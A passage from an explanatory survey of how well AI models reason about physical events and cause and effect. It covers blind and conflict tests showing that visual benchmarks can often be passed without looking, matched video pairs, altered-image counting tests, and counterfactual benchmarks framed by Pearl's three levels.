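The hint sets out the calculation but still leaves some work to the model, and the remaining errors show which predictions are hardest to work through. With the hint, the four Anthropic models that answered every problem were right 84% to 100% of the time when a seesaw or a pit decided the outcome, but only 61% to 68% of the time when a pendulum did. The pendulum calculation has two stages, because the ball first strikes the hanging weight and the weight then swings towards the person. The hint made almost no difference on problems with a jump over a wall, which require following more than one possible path.

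The calculation helped OpenAI's newest models less. On the full set, it raised GPT-6-Astra from 75% to 80% and GPT-6.1-Sol from 75% to 81%, while the older GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 59% to 88%. The newer models may already do much of the calculation themselves, which would explain their small gains but not why they scored lower than the older one with the hint. They may sometimes use their own estimates instead of the values in the hint.

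The smallest freely available models improved little even when given the full calculation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 47% to 54% and stayed close to chance throughout. Better vision would probably not help a model like this with these problems until it could also carry out the steps of the calculation.

A simulator can take over the last step entirely. In *PhysMent* (2026), language models solve physics problems by consulting a simulator over several rounds. With more rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7%. GPT-5.5 peaked at 51.4% with a limit of five rounds, and DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5 showed no steady improvement. Some models had trouble using the simulator's results. GLM-5 based its reasoning on those results most consistently but ranked fourth in accuracy. DeepSeek R1 did this least consistently, and its average accuracy was close to the best model's, apparently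 because it relied more on its existing knowledge.

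## Whether visual tests can be passed without looking

A model can gain points on a visual test without looking at the scene. Suppose a video shows a wine glass rolling off a table, and the question is what happens when the glass hits the stone floor. Most people could answer without watching the video. A model can do the same by using a language prior, an expectation learned from text. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) points out that the wording of a question about pouring, sliding or colliding can narrow down the event so much that a model doesn't have to find it in the video.

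Researchers have two ways to check whether a model can pass a visual test without looking. In a blind test, they remove the picture or video and ask the same questions. In a conflict test, they keep the video but word the question to contradict what it shows, to see which one the model follows.

### What a blind score reveals

The simplest measure of what looking contributes is

gain = score with the video − score without it

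If a model scores 98% on a test with the video and 95% without it, at most three points of its score depend on the video. The model may have used the video on every question, but the 98% is hardly evidence of that, because it would have scored 95% without the video.

A visual test that can be passed without looking distorts comparisons in two ways. If people score 99% and a model scores nearly as high, the model seems to understand video almost as well as they do, although answering the questions hardly requires watching it. The test can also make image training look useless. If a text-only model scores 95%, a vision-language model with perfect sight can beat it by only five points.

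### Physical events with and without the video

Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *ChronoPhyBench*, using questions about real physical events. They collected more than 10,000 online videos and had Google's Gemini write descriptions and questions. Reviewers with a background in physics discarded about 40% of the questions and corrected the rest. For the conflict test, Gemini inserted plausible but false statements, and the reviewers discarded nearly 45% of the resulting questions as too ambiguous or impossible to settle from the video. In one example, the question describes a train as moving from right to left, but in the video it moves from left to right. A model that relies on the wording may predict a collision instead of pointing out the mistake.

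The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | With video | Without video | Gain from video | Wording contradicts video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.22 | 95.01 | 3.21 | 93.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.35 | 93.85 | 3.50 | 69.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.58 | 90.01 | 3.57 | 48.62 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.11 | 85.16 | 4.95 | 44.00 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84.67 | 78.61 | 6.06 | 44.67 |

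No model gained much more than six points from the video, so the standard questions barely test sight. The conflict test, in which the wording contradicts the video, reveals differences that the blind test misses. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B score within about a point of each other both with and without the video, but on the conflict test GPT-5.4 loses fewer than five points and Qwen3-VL-32B loses 28.

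Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading closed models often bypass the video entirely, but their results support only the weaker claim that GPT-5.4 could have ignored it on most of the standard questions. Its 93.66% on the conflict test suggests that it used the video when a question required it, though this is uncertain because the researchers don't report a run of the conflict questions without the video. A model might use its knowledge of physics to reject a false statement that describes something impossible, but it would need the video to reject a false statement about the direction of a train.

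The study has other limits. It reports blind results for only five of the 25 models. Gemini drafted both the standard questions and the false statements, so the wording may contain patterns that help other language models guess the answers, and the false statements may exploit some models' weaknesses more than others'. The text also describes what is happening, so a model without the video is in much the same position as a text-only model given a written description. A score of 95% may therefore partly reflect good physical common sense about situations described in words, not just guessing.

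### Choosing and ordering frames

Zhu and colleagues also designed two tasks in which words should help less. In one, a model sees the start of an event and picks the frame that comes next. The wrong options show the same objects in physically wrong positions or shapes. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 72.5% of the time with three options and 70.5% with six. Corrected for guessing, its score rises from 59% to 65%, so the extra wrong frames did not mislead it. The uncorrected score of the freely available InternVL-3 38B fell from 41% to 16%, which is no better than chance.

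In the other task, the model puts shuffled frames in order. GPT-5.5 did this correctly 72% of the time with three frames but only 40.5% with four. Lucky guesses explain little of the drop, since the scores corrected for guessing are 66% and 38%. Four frames also require more correct judgments, because they form six pairs rather than three. If GPT-5.5 had the same independent chance of ordering any pair correctly, a score of 72% on three frames would imply about 52% on four. Its actual score was 40.5%, so longer sequences seem to cause some additional difficulty.

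In one problem from the next-frame task, a hairdryer blows at some paper, and the right answer is the frame in which the paper begins to flutter. The model picked one in which the paper was already far away. In another problem, it chose a full splash over the moment a drop of water first touches the surface. A model might make these mistakes if it could predict the outcome of an event but not identify how far the event had progressed. The researchers didn't run these tasks with the candidate frames alone, so it may be possible to get some of the answers from those frames by themselves.

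### Questions that never needed the picture

This problem was already common in tests with still pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found a question in one popular benchmark that asked for the capital of Nebraska, and another that asked for the shape of "the round dirt circle". The researchers gave eight language models the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, both science benchmarks, at least six models answered correctly.

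Some vision-language models also seemed to have been trained on the test questions. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU, a test of college subjects, with the pictures and 43.6% without them. The language model it was built on, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. Seeing the pictures accounted for only 1.2 points of Sphinx's 19-point lead over Mixtral. Memorised questions may not explain all of the rest, because language models sometimes refuse to answer when a question mentions a missing picture. Mixtral scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which made refusals rarer.

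The researchers built a benchmark called MMStar to address this problem. They began with 22,401 existing questions and kept the 11,607 that no more than two of the eight language models could answer. Human reviewers then selected 1,500 that required the picture. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 57.1% on these questions with high-resolution pictures and 13.5% without pictures.

The 43.6-point gain overstates how much the pictures helped GPT-4V, because without them it scored below the 24.6% expected from random answers. It probably scored that low partly because it refused to answer and partly because the researchers had used a closely related model to filter the questions. The pictures added 32.5 points when measured from chance.

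Later models do this too. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 will describe a picture that isn't there and reason from the description. In every combination of model and benchmark in the study, the score without pictures was more than half the score with them, though these scores include lucky guesses.

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks, sampling up to 300 questions from each. They tried to answer the questions with progressively more information, starting with only the answer options. On 35 benchmarks, a method that used no frames beat a model that had the full video or came within five points of it. This was true of 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help to write many benchmarks, leave clues in the wording.

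Some of the 35 benchmarks may have well-written questions. If a test is so hard that a model scores near chance even with the video, guessing will come within five points of that score even when the wording contains no clues to the answer.

The audit by Song and colleagues also tested models with the frames shuffled. On the 51 benchmarks where they could make the comparison, models kept a median of 96% of their original score. Because a cause comes before its effect, questions that a model can answer equally well from shuffled frames are poor evidence that it has followed what caused what.

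Song and colleagues screened out questions that small models could answer by shortcuts, then assembled 840 of the hardest that remained. GPT-6-Astra scored 79.3% on these when given the video and tools for inspecting it, but 18.7% from the text alone. At least one leading model therefore depends on the video for most of its score. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the video. On the 210 spatial and physical questions, GPT-6-Astra scored 80.4% and the volunteers 56.0%.

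On the test by Guo and colleagues, people scored almost 40 points higher than GPT-6-Astra. Question selection probably explains much of this reversal, since Guo and colleagues favoured questions that people find easy, while Song and colleagues looked for questions that weaker models got wrong. GPT-6-Astra also had inspection tools in the Video-Index test. Whether people or models score higher can therefore depend on which questions the researchers keep and what help the model gets.

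### Two videos with opposite answers

Another remedy is to make guessing less effective. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025) introduces 55,000 questions about videos from nine sources. Each question comes with two almost identical videos that require different answers. Punzo and colleagues explain that a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos.

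A model that always answers from prior expectations instead of the videos gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero. Random guessing between two answers scores 25%, since the chance of two correct guesses is 0.5 × 0.5.

The rule also reveals weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly for both videos in 40% of pairs and gives the same answer to both videos in the rest. It will get one video right in each of the remaining pairs, so its ordinary accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, while its score on pairs is 40%. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model tested at the time scored 40.2% on these pairs, compared with 92.9% for people.

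*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to events that people expect but don't happen. In one video a ball knocks over some dominoes, and in its partner the ball rolls past without touching them. In other pairs, a hammer hits glass and the glass doesn't break. To answer correctly, a model has to detect details such as the gap between the ball and the dominoes. It can't rely on checking for violations of physics, because nothing in these videos is physically impossible.

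GPT-4o was right about both videos in 32% of the near-miss pairs and 53% of the pairs in which the usual consequence doesn't follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 23% and 42%. The test has only about 40 such pairs, and both models are now old.

Zhao and colleagues also examined why a smaller model, VideoLLaMA3, failed on the dominoes. The model correctly reported the gap when asked about positions in a single frame, but when asked about the event, it described a collision that hadn't happened. After further training on physics questions, it explained the collision more elaborately. This is only one example, but it shows how physical knowledge can make a wrong answer more convincing.

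Training on matched pairs worked better. It raised VideoLLaMA3's score on the full test, which also includes impossible events, from 13.7% to 41.7%. The training and test pairs were produced the same way, so the improvement may be smaller on other videos.

### Five-legged dogs

Researchers can also alter a picture so that it contradicts what is usual. They often call these counterfactual images, but the questions are about what the picture shows, not what would have happened if something had been different.

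In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures such as birds with three legs, dogs with five, and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what someone would expect without looking. A linear probe on the output of image encoders got the number of legs right 95% of the time, so that output evidently contained information about the extra leg.

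Some of those tasks, such as counting the rows on a game board, are hard for other reasons. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used mostly small numbers of clearly visible parts, in 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The 16 models tested, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Majority votes among 25 people were right 98.9% of the time on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones.

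When the models were wrong about an altered picture, 77% of their answers gave the usual number. If they had simply been bad at counting, their mistakes would have been more varied. They were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, while the freely available Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. A test with only ordinary pictures would therefore have ranked Sonnet 5 above Gemma-4-31B, even though it is worse at noticing changes.

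Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, which suggests that the models recognise the parrot in the picture and then recall how many parts parrots have. They could have learned that from text, pictures or both, so "language prior" may be too narrow a name for this expectation.

The effect varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, but its accuracy on industrial pictures rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

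### When following an expectation is a mistake

Defenders of the models can reply that relying on background knowledge is sensible. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model miscounts an ordinary dog as having five legs one time in 100. In a million dog pictures, it will count five legs on about 100 dogs that have them and on about 10,000 that don't. When it counts five, the dog has four legs about 99% of the time, so the model should usually answer four despite its count.

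People rely on expectations too. Vo and colleagues found that people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the altered pictures. On the Video-Index questions, volunteers who couldn't see the video scored 17.5%, almost the same as GPT-6-Astra. Common sense requires expectations, because a photograph of a glass over the edge of a table doesn't show the fall. Song and colleagues accept that tests of knowledge might reasonably be exempt from the text-only check. By the same reasoning, a question about dropped porcelain can be a fair test of physical common sense even if it can be answered without the picture, as long as researchers don't count the answer as evidence that a model can see.

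The calculation about dogs changes when unusual pictures are common. If half the pictures show five legs, a count of five is right about 99% of the time, and the model should trust it. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures had been altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The defence no longer works here, because the models had reason to expect unusual pictures and were explicitly told to report what was in them.

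Relying on expectation also fails when the answer depends on a visible detail that makes the case unusual. Nearly every glass stays on a table when someone bumps the table, so a model that always predicts this will almost always be right. It will be wrong about a glass that overhangs the edge, but that would barely lower its score on a benchmark of ordinary kitchen scenes.

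## Cause-and-effect and counterfactual questions in words and in pictures

The dispute over image training often concerns questions such as why a glass broke, what a bump will do, or what would have happened if the floor had been softer. Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. A model may answer questions well at one level but be unable to answer those at the next.

### Pearl's three levels

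Association, the lowest level, covers what tends to go with what, such as how often a cup lying on a tiled floor is broken. Someone can answer such a question by counting cups, without knowing what breaks them. The usual notation is P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* is observed.

Intervention is about what happens to *Y* when someone changes *X*, written P(*Y* | do(*X*)). Suppose a family uses plastic cups in a carpeted nursery and glass ones in a tiled kitchen. Broken cups will be rare in the nursery, partly because of the carpet and partly because of the plastic. Carpeting the kitchen would therefore save fewer glasses than one would expect from comparing the number of broken cups in each room.

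At the highest level, a counterfactual question is about a particular event that has already happened. For example, if this cup fell on tile and broke, would it have broken on carpet?

Several benchmarks use these levels. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) tests vision-language models with questions at all three. For the upper two, a model must first write a short chain of causes, such as a strong wind pushing on umbrellas until they topple. *CLADDER* has 10,000 written questions, with answers that a program calculates from diagrams of causes and effects. It tests whether a model can follow formal rules of causal inference, which most people never learn, so a model's score is weak evidence about its common sense.

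### Would the cup have broken on carpet?

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the facts of the case from what happened, change one of them, and predict the outcome again. Suppose a type of cup breaks if it falls more than 0.6 metres onto tile or more than 1.2 metres onto carpet. One fell 0.9 metres onto tile and broke. The facts of the case are the 0.9-metre height and the tile floor. If the floor is changed to carpet, the height is still 0.9 metres, which is below the 1.2-metre limit for carpet, so the cup would have survived.

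A video of the accident could show the height, the floor and the outcome, but not the 1.2-metre limit, because nothing in it falls on carpet. The limit has to come from a rule, which a model might have learned from text or from other videos. The height estimate needn't be exact, since any value between 0.6 and 1.2 metres gives the same answer.

A model could also get this question right just by assuming that things dropped on carpet don't break. That assumption would give the wrong answer to a second question about a fall of 1.5 metres, because the cup would then break on either floor.

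Inferring the facts takes more work when something important is hidden. Suppose the cups come in three equally common kinds that look identical.

| Kind of cup | Breaks on tile above | Breaks on carpet above | After falling 0.9 m onto tile | After falling 0.9 m onto carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | Broken | Broken |
| Ordinary | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | Broken | Intact |
| Sturdy | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | Intact | Intact |

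If someone picks a cup at random and drops it 0.9 metres onto carpet, it has a one in three chance of breaking, which is the answer to an intervention question. But a cup that has already broken on tile can't be sturdy. It is equally likely to be fragile or ordinary, so the chance that it would have broken on carpet is one in two. The answer to the counterfactual question has to take into account what the accident shows about the cup.

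Counterfactual questions are a problem for the view that models can learn everyday physics by predicting what happens next. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers events with a hidden disturbance, such as a current pushing a boat. It proves that a world model trained only on records of what happened can't determine by itself what a different action would have led to under the same disturbance, however large the model is and however many records it has. This is because each record shows the result of only one action under one disturbance.

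The paper also gives a remedy that needs no further training:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

If a model predicts that a boat steering straight will stay on its line, but the boat ends up 3 metres to the east, the observed drift already includes the effect of the current. To estimate where the boat would have ended up if it had steered left, the method adds the predicted difference between steering left and steering straight to that drift. If the model predicts that steering left would have taken the boat 2 metres west, the estimate is 3 + (−2 − 0), or 1 metre east. On four simulators, this method raised the share of the variation in counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

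The remedy is an approximation that assumes the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it is most accurate over short times. It works better for drifting boats than for breaking cups, since a cup either breaks or doesn't, which leaves no drift to add. Still, it shows that a model trained to predict may need only a small addition to answer some counterfactual questions.

### Everyday causes in words

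In 2012, programs scored about 65% on COPA, the test of choosing the more likely cause or result. In its 2020 report on GPT-3, OpenAI listed 70.6% for a large version of BERT, 92.0% for GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, and 94.8% for the best model trained on the test's own practice questions. After correction for guessing, the scores rise from 30% in 2012 to 41%, 84% and 90%. These were all text-only models, so by 2020 text was enough to answer nearly all of COPA's questions.

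COPA doesn't require reasoning at Pearl's upper levels, though. A model can often pick the right alternative because the words in it tend to appear with those in the premise, as "tipped" and "bottle" do with "poured". In 2019 Kavumba and colleagues found that some words were more common in COPA's right answers than in its wrong ones, and that BERT did worse on questions without these clues.

Frohberg and Binder (2022) wrote *CRASS*, a test of everyday counterfactuals in words. In one question, a woman opens a treasure chest, and the model must say what would have happened if she hadn't. The six leading models they tested had considerable room for improvement. The chest question is about as simple as a counterfactual can be, because undoing the action also undoes its result. The cup question is harder because removing the tile doesn't determine what would happen on carpet.

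### Worlds with different laws

Models might answer such questions by recalling what usually happens. One way to rule this out is to invent a world where something else happens. In July 2026, Zhang tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*.

Zhang used three worlds. In the first, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is up. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity of a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, such as the swing of a pendulum or the heat of a sealed cup.

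The models received 10 to 12 observations in plain language, but not these laws. They had to work out rules that explained the observations, without using terms such as "acceleration" or "energy". They then had to restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, predict what would happen in new situations, and check their own work for mistakes. Each task took place in a new session, where the model had access only to its earlier answers. Each model made five attempts in each world, and an attempt passed only if the rules, the restatement and every prediction were right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised.

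| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force sets speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With five attempts each, a difference of one or two passes could easily be luck. The marking was also strict. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Ignoring organisation raises the number of passes in that world from 6 of 15 to 9.

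Some of the failures are debatable too. One of Claude's mistakes in Aristotle's world was predicting that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air. Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible, but none of Zhang's eight conditions for a correct theory of that world mentions a vacuum.

Gemini's failures are easier to interpret. In four of its five attempts in the first world, it defaulted to the rules of ordinary physics, despite observations that contradicted those rules.

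In Decay World, models got directions right more reliably than quantities. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models usually went wrong by assuming that energy was what decayed and working back from it. For example, a spring in this world that starts by swinging 10 cm swings only 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy were losing 1% a second, the swing would still be about 6 cm.

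This finding is weaker than it seems, because everything in Decay World shrinks, and a model that detects this can hardly get a direction wrong. The pattern also comes only from Decay World. In the world where force sets speed, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with an amount taken from ordinary physics.

The models were poor at checking their own work. When an attempt contained a physics mistake, they reported finding none in at least two-thirds of cases.

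These worlds also differ from an ordinary counterfactual like the question about the cup, which changes one fact but keeps the physical laws. Zhang changed the laws and required the models to infer them. A model could fail at that and still correctly predict what happens to a cup that falls on carpet.

### Removing an object from a video

Video tests can include questions about a single change to a scene. For *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) made 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding across a table and colliding. Descriptive questions ask about what is in the video, such as an object's colour. Counterfactual questions ask which events would happen if, for example, one of the objects weren't there. Because a physics engine generated the movements, it could also supply the answers.

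The table shows accuracy in percent. Each counterfactual question lists up to four events, and a model must judge them all correctly to get the whole question right.

| Model | Descriptive | Counterfactual, single events | Counterfactual, whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 50.1 | 10.3 |
| LSTM, sees only the question | 34.7 | 53.8 | 3.1 |
| TbD-net | 79.5 | 56.1 | 4.4 |
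| MAC, told where each object is | 86.4 | 63.5 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 74.1 | 42.2 |

TbD-net could describe the videos fairly well but did hardly better on counterfactual questions than a model that never saw the videos. The drop from 79.5% on descriptive questions to 4.4% on counterfactual ones exaggerates the gap, because a counterfactual question counts as right only if the model judges every event in it correctly. Right and wrong events are equally common, so a model that tends to give the same answer for every event will get almost no whole question right. The scores on single events are a fairer measure, and they are still close to chance.

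NS-DR, the researchers' own system, did best because its design matches Pearl's three steps. One part identifies the objects and tracks their movements, a program removes the object named in the question, and a network trained on collisions predicts the new paths. NS-DR needed extra training labels, such as outlines of the objects, and its predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted.

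Models can answer counterfactual questions without a separate simulator. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind reported that Aloe, a neural network that learned to relate objects to one another, got about 76% of whole counterfactual questions right without one. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model that learns by predicting objects hidden from it, so it has to infer them from the other objects. Its largest gains in visual reasoning were on counterfactual questions. Both results support the idea that what a model has to predict during training matters as much as whether it sees video. But the questions involve sliding cubes of equal size, and in a kitchen a model would also have to know that cups, unlike cushions, break.

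### Adding an "if" to a photograph

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *What If the TV Was Off?*, turned ordinary questions about photographs into counterfactual ones. For a photograph in which one of the cats is on a TV screen, "How many cats are in the image?" becomes a question about how many there would be if the TV were off. The collection, C-VQA, has 3,144 counterfactual questions about photographs and 3,000 about computer-generated pictures of flowers and dots.

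The added condition lowered scores. ViperGPT, which answers by writing a short program, fell from 83.8% to 71.4% when the condition only added or removed some objects, and from 78.6% to 30.2% when the model had to work out which objects the condition affected, as in the question about the cats. No family of models handled the conditions consistently, and GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, couldn't solve the test.

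A model can fail the yes-or-no questions for reasons other than a lack of causal knowledge. The added condition usually reversed the original answer, as in "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?" A model that ignored the condition would therefore get wrong nearly every question it had originally got right. VisProg, another program-writing system, scored 75.4% on the original questions, so ignoring every condition would have given it about 25% on the new ones. It scored 29.5%, probably because it failed to process the conditions at all.

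Knowing that a cat is no longer asleep after someone wakes it doesn't require a photograph. Questions about adding two objects are mostly arithmetic once the model has counted. The TV question requires both the picture and some knowledge of how the world works, but few of C-VQA's examples involve anything falling, spilling or breaking.

### Questions about real activities

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is closer to everyday life because it uses videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint while cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles or playing sports. Each question has five options and comes in two versions, with the wrong answers reworded and reordered. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

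The table shows accuracy in percent. Anticipation questions are about what will happen next, and hypothetical questions are about what else could happen in the same situation. The last column is for a text-only model that received the questions without any description of the video.

| Type of question | Pairs of questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
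| Descriptive | 288 | 91 | 76 | 65 | 25 |
| Planning | 141 | 84 | 69 | 54 | 28 |
| Anticipation | 208 | 84 | 45 | 37 | 19 |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 77 | 49 | 47 | 35 |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 76 | 52 | 34 | 25 |
| All | 793 | 85 | 62 | 51 | 25 |

Counterfactual questions were among the hardest for people too. The gap between people and Gemini was widest on anticipation, at 38 points, compared with 27 on counterfactual questions and 15 on descriptive ones. This fits other tests in which models described a scene better than they predicted what would come next.

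All these gaps are too wide because the scoring was stricter for models. No person saw both versions of a question, so people needed only one right answer where models needed two. When the researchers counted each version separately, Gemini's overall score rose to 72% and its counterfactual score to 62%, which cuts the counterfactual gap from 27 points to 15. The choice of questions also favoured people, because the researchers had discarded those where the most common human answer was wrong and those that a text-only model could answer in both versions without the video.

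The counterfactual questions are also less physical than their name suggests. One asks whether a basketball player would have another ball available if the current one got away. The answer depends on noticing a ball on the balcony or the floor, and hardly on cause and effect. People who saw only the last frame of each video scored 69% on the counterfactual questions, so most of them can be answered without following the movement.

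GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both old, and Gemini ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. But the more recent *CaST-Bench* (2026) reports that models still struggle with causal questions about video. They answer more accurately when their reasoning includes a correct chain of causes tied to particular moments and places.

### Naming the causes

A right answer doesn't show that a model knows why it is right. In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this understanding with CausalPhys, a set of 3,062 questions about pictures and videos. For each question, experts drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Models had to explain their answers, and GPT-4o judged how much of the diagram each explanation covered.

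The measure of most interest is relation awareness:

relation awareness = arrows that the explanation expresses / arrows in the diagram

A diagram for the overhanging glass might have four arrows: overhang to tipping, bump to tipping, tipping to fall, and fall to breakage. An explanation that the bump tips the glass and the glass falls covers two of the four arrows, so it scores 50%.

InternVL3, a freely available model with 78 billion parameters, answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 58.9%. On average, InternVL3's explanations mentioned 70% of the objects, properties and events in the diagrams, but only 31% of the relations between them. GPT-4o's figures were 68% and 28%. Tang and colleagues conclude that models can identify what is in a scene without understanding how the parts affect one another.

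People leave obvious causes out of their explanations, and models that learned from people's writing may do the same, which would lower their relation awareness even when they recognize the causes. Someone who writes that the glass broke because of the bump probably knows that it fell. Relation awareness can also change independently of accuracy. Further training on answers alone raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2-VL-7B from 53% to 68% but lowered its relation awareness from 21% to 9%. The researchers see this as a sign of guessing, but a model trained to give bare answers would naturally explain less.

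Training on explanations built from the diagrams worked better, raising accuracy to 71% and relation awareness to 26%. The improvement carried over to PhysBench, the broad test of physical knowledge, where the model's score rose from 58.3% to 62.3% without further training. This gain is better evidence than the CausalPhys scores that the model had learned something about physical relations.

Tang and colleagues also report that open models match proprietary ones, but only InternVL3 did. The next best open model scored 52.7%, below all four proprietary models. The seven open models averaged 47% and the four proprietary ones 57%. Many of the open models were much smaller than InternVL3, so InternVL3's result suggests that a large open model could compete. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

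CausalPhys doesn't test counterfactuals in Pearl's strict sense, although its designers link one of its four categories to his counterfactual level. Questions in that category ask which tool or action would achieve a goal. Answering them requires predicting the effects of actions, but not inferring something hidden from a past outcome, as the broken cup example did.

### Which event caused which

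Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, came closest to giving both kinds of model the same causal questions. (This is not the Weng who studied captions.) Their test pairs a photograph with two sentences that differ only in the direction of cause. For a woman with an umbrella, in one sentence the rain causes her to hold it, and in the other she causes the rain. The researchers made the pairs from 5,458 existing questions about photographs and worded each pair in 12 ways, using phrases such as "is due to" and "leads to".

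People were right at least 98% of the time, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same kinds of model did much better at recognising the objects and activities in the pictures. The researchers suggest that the low scores come from the training captions, since only about 0.08% of captions in a sample from LAION and 0.01% of those in COCO contained a causal expression. Further training on examples of right and wrong causal order raised one model's score from 51% to 61%.

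Scores also depended on wording. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice word order, scored 60% to 70% on phrases that put the effect first, such as "is due to", but 26% to 39% on phrases that put the cause first, such as "leads to". A model would show this pattern if it preferred sentences that mention the umbrella before the rain, whatever the words between them. Its 51% average therefore seems to reflect a preference for one word order and is weak evidence of what it knows about cause and effect.

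The test also included the text-only model Vicuna and its vision-language counterpart, LLaVA 1.5. Vicuna received only the sentences, while the other models also received the photograph.

| Model | Input | First set of photographs | Second set of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Sentences | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Sentences and picture | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Sentences and picture | 58.1 | 57.2 |
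| Qwen3-VL | Sentences and picture | 42.0 | 43.7 |

LLaVA 1.5 did two points better than Vicuna on one set and four points worse on the other, so image training and the picture together made no consistent difference. LLaVA had both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers took Vicuna's low score as a sign that the test can't be solved from text alone, but people don't need a photograph to know that umbrellas don't cause rain, and text-only models had done well on COPA's questions about causes years earlier. Vicuna's score probably reflects the test's method, which compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" to each sentence. Qwen3-VL scored well below chance, which suggests the same kind of problem.

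The text-only result on CausalVQA is also a poor comparison. Qwen2.5-72B scored 35% on the counterfactual questions, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46% with the video. But the text-only model had no description of the scene, so it had no information about whether there was another ball on the floor.

None of these studies cleanly compares the two kinds of model on causal questions. Studies that matched the models' training don't provide that comparison either, because their written tests were mostly about household solutions and spatial relations. The COPA scores show that a model can answer simple questions about everyday causes without being trained on images. The low video scores show that some image-trained models had trouble with causal questions about videos, but a text-only model given full descriptions of the scenes might have had the same trouble.
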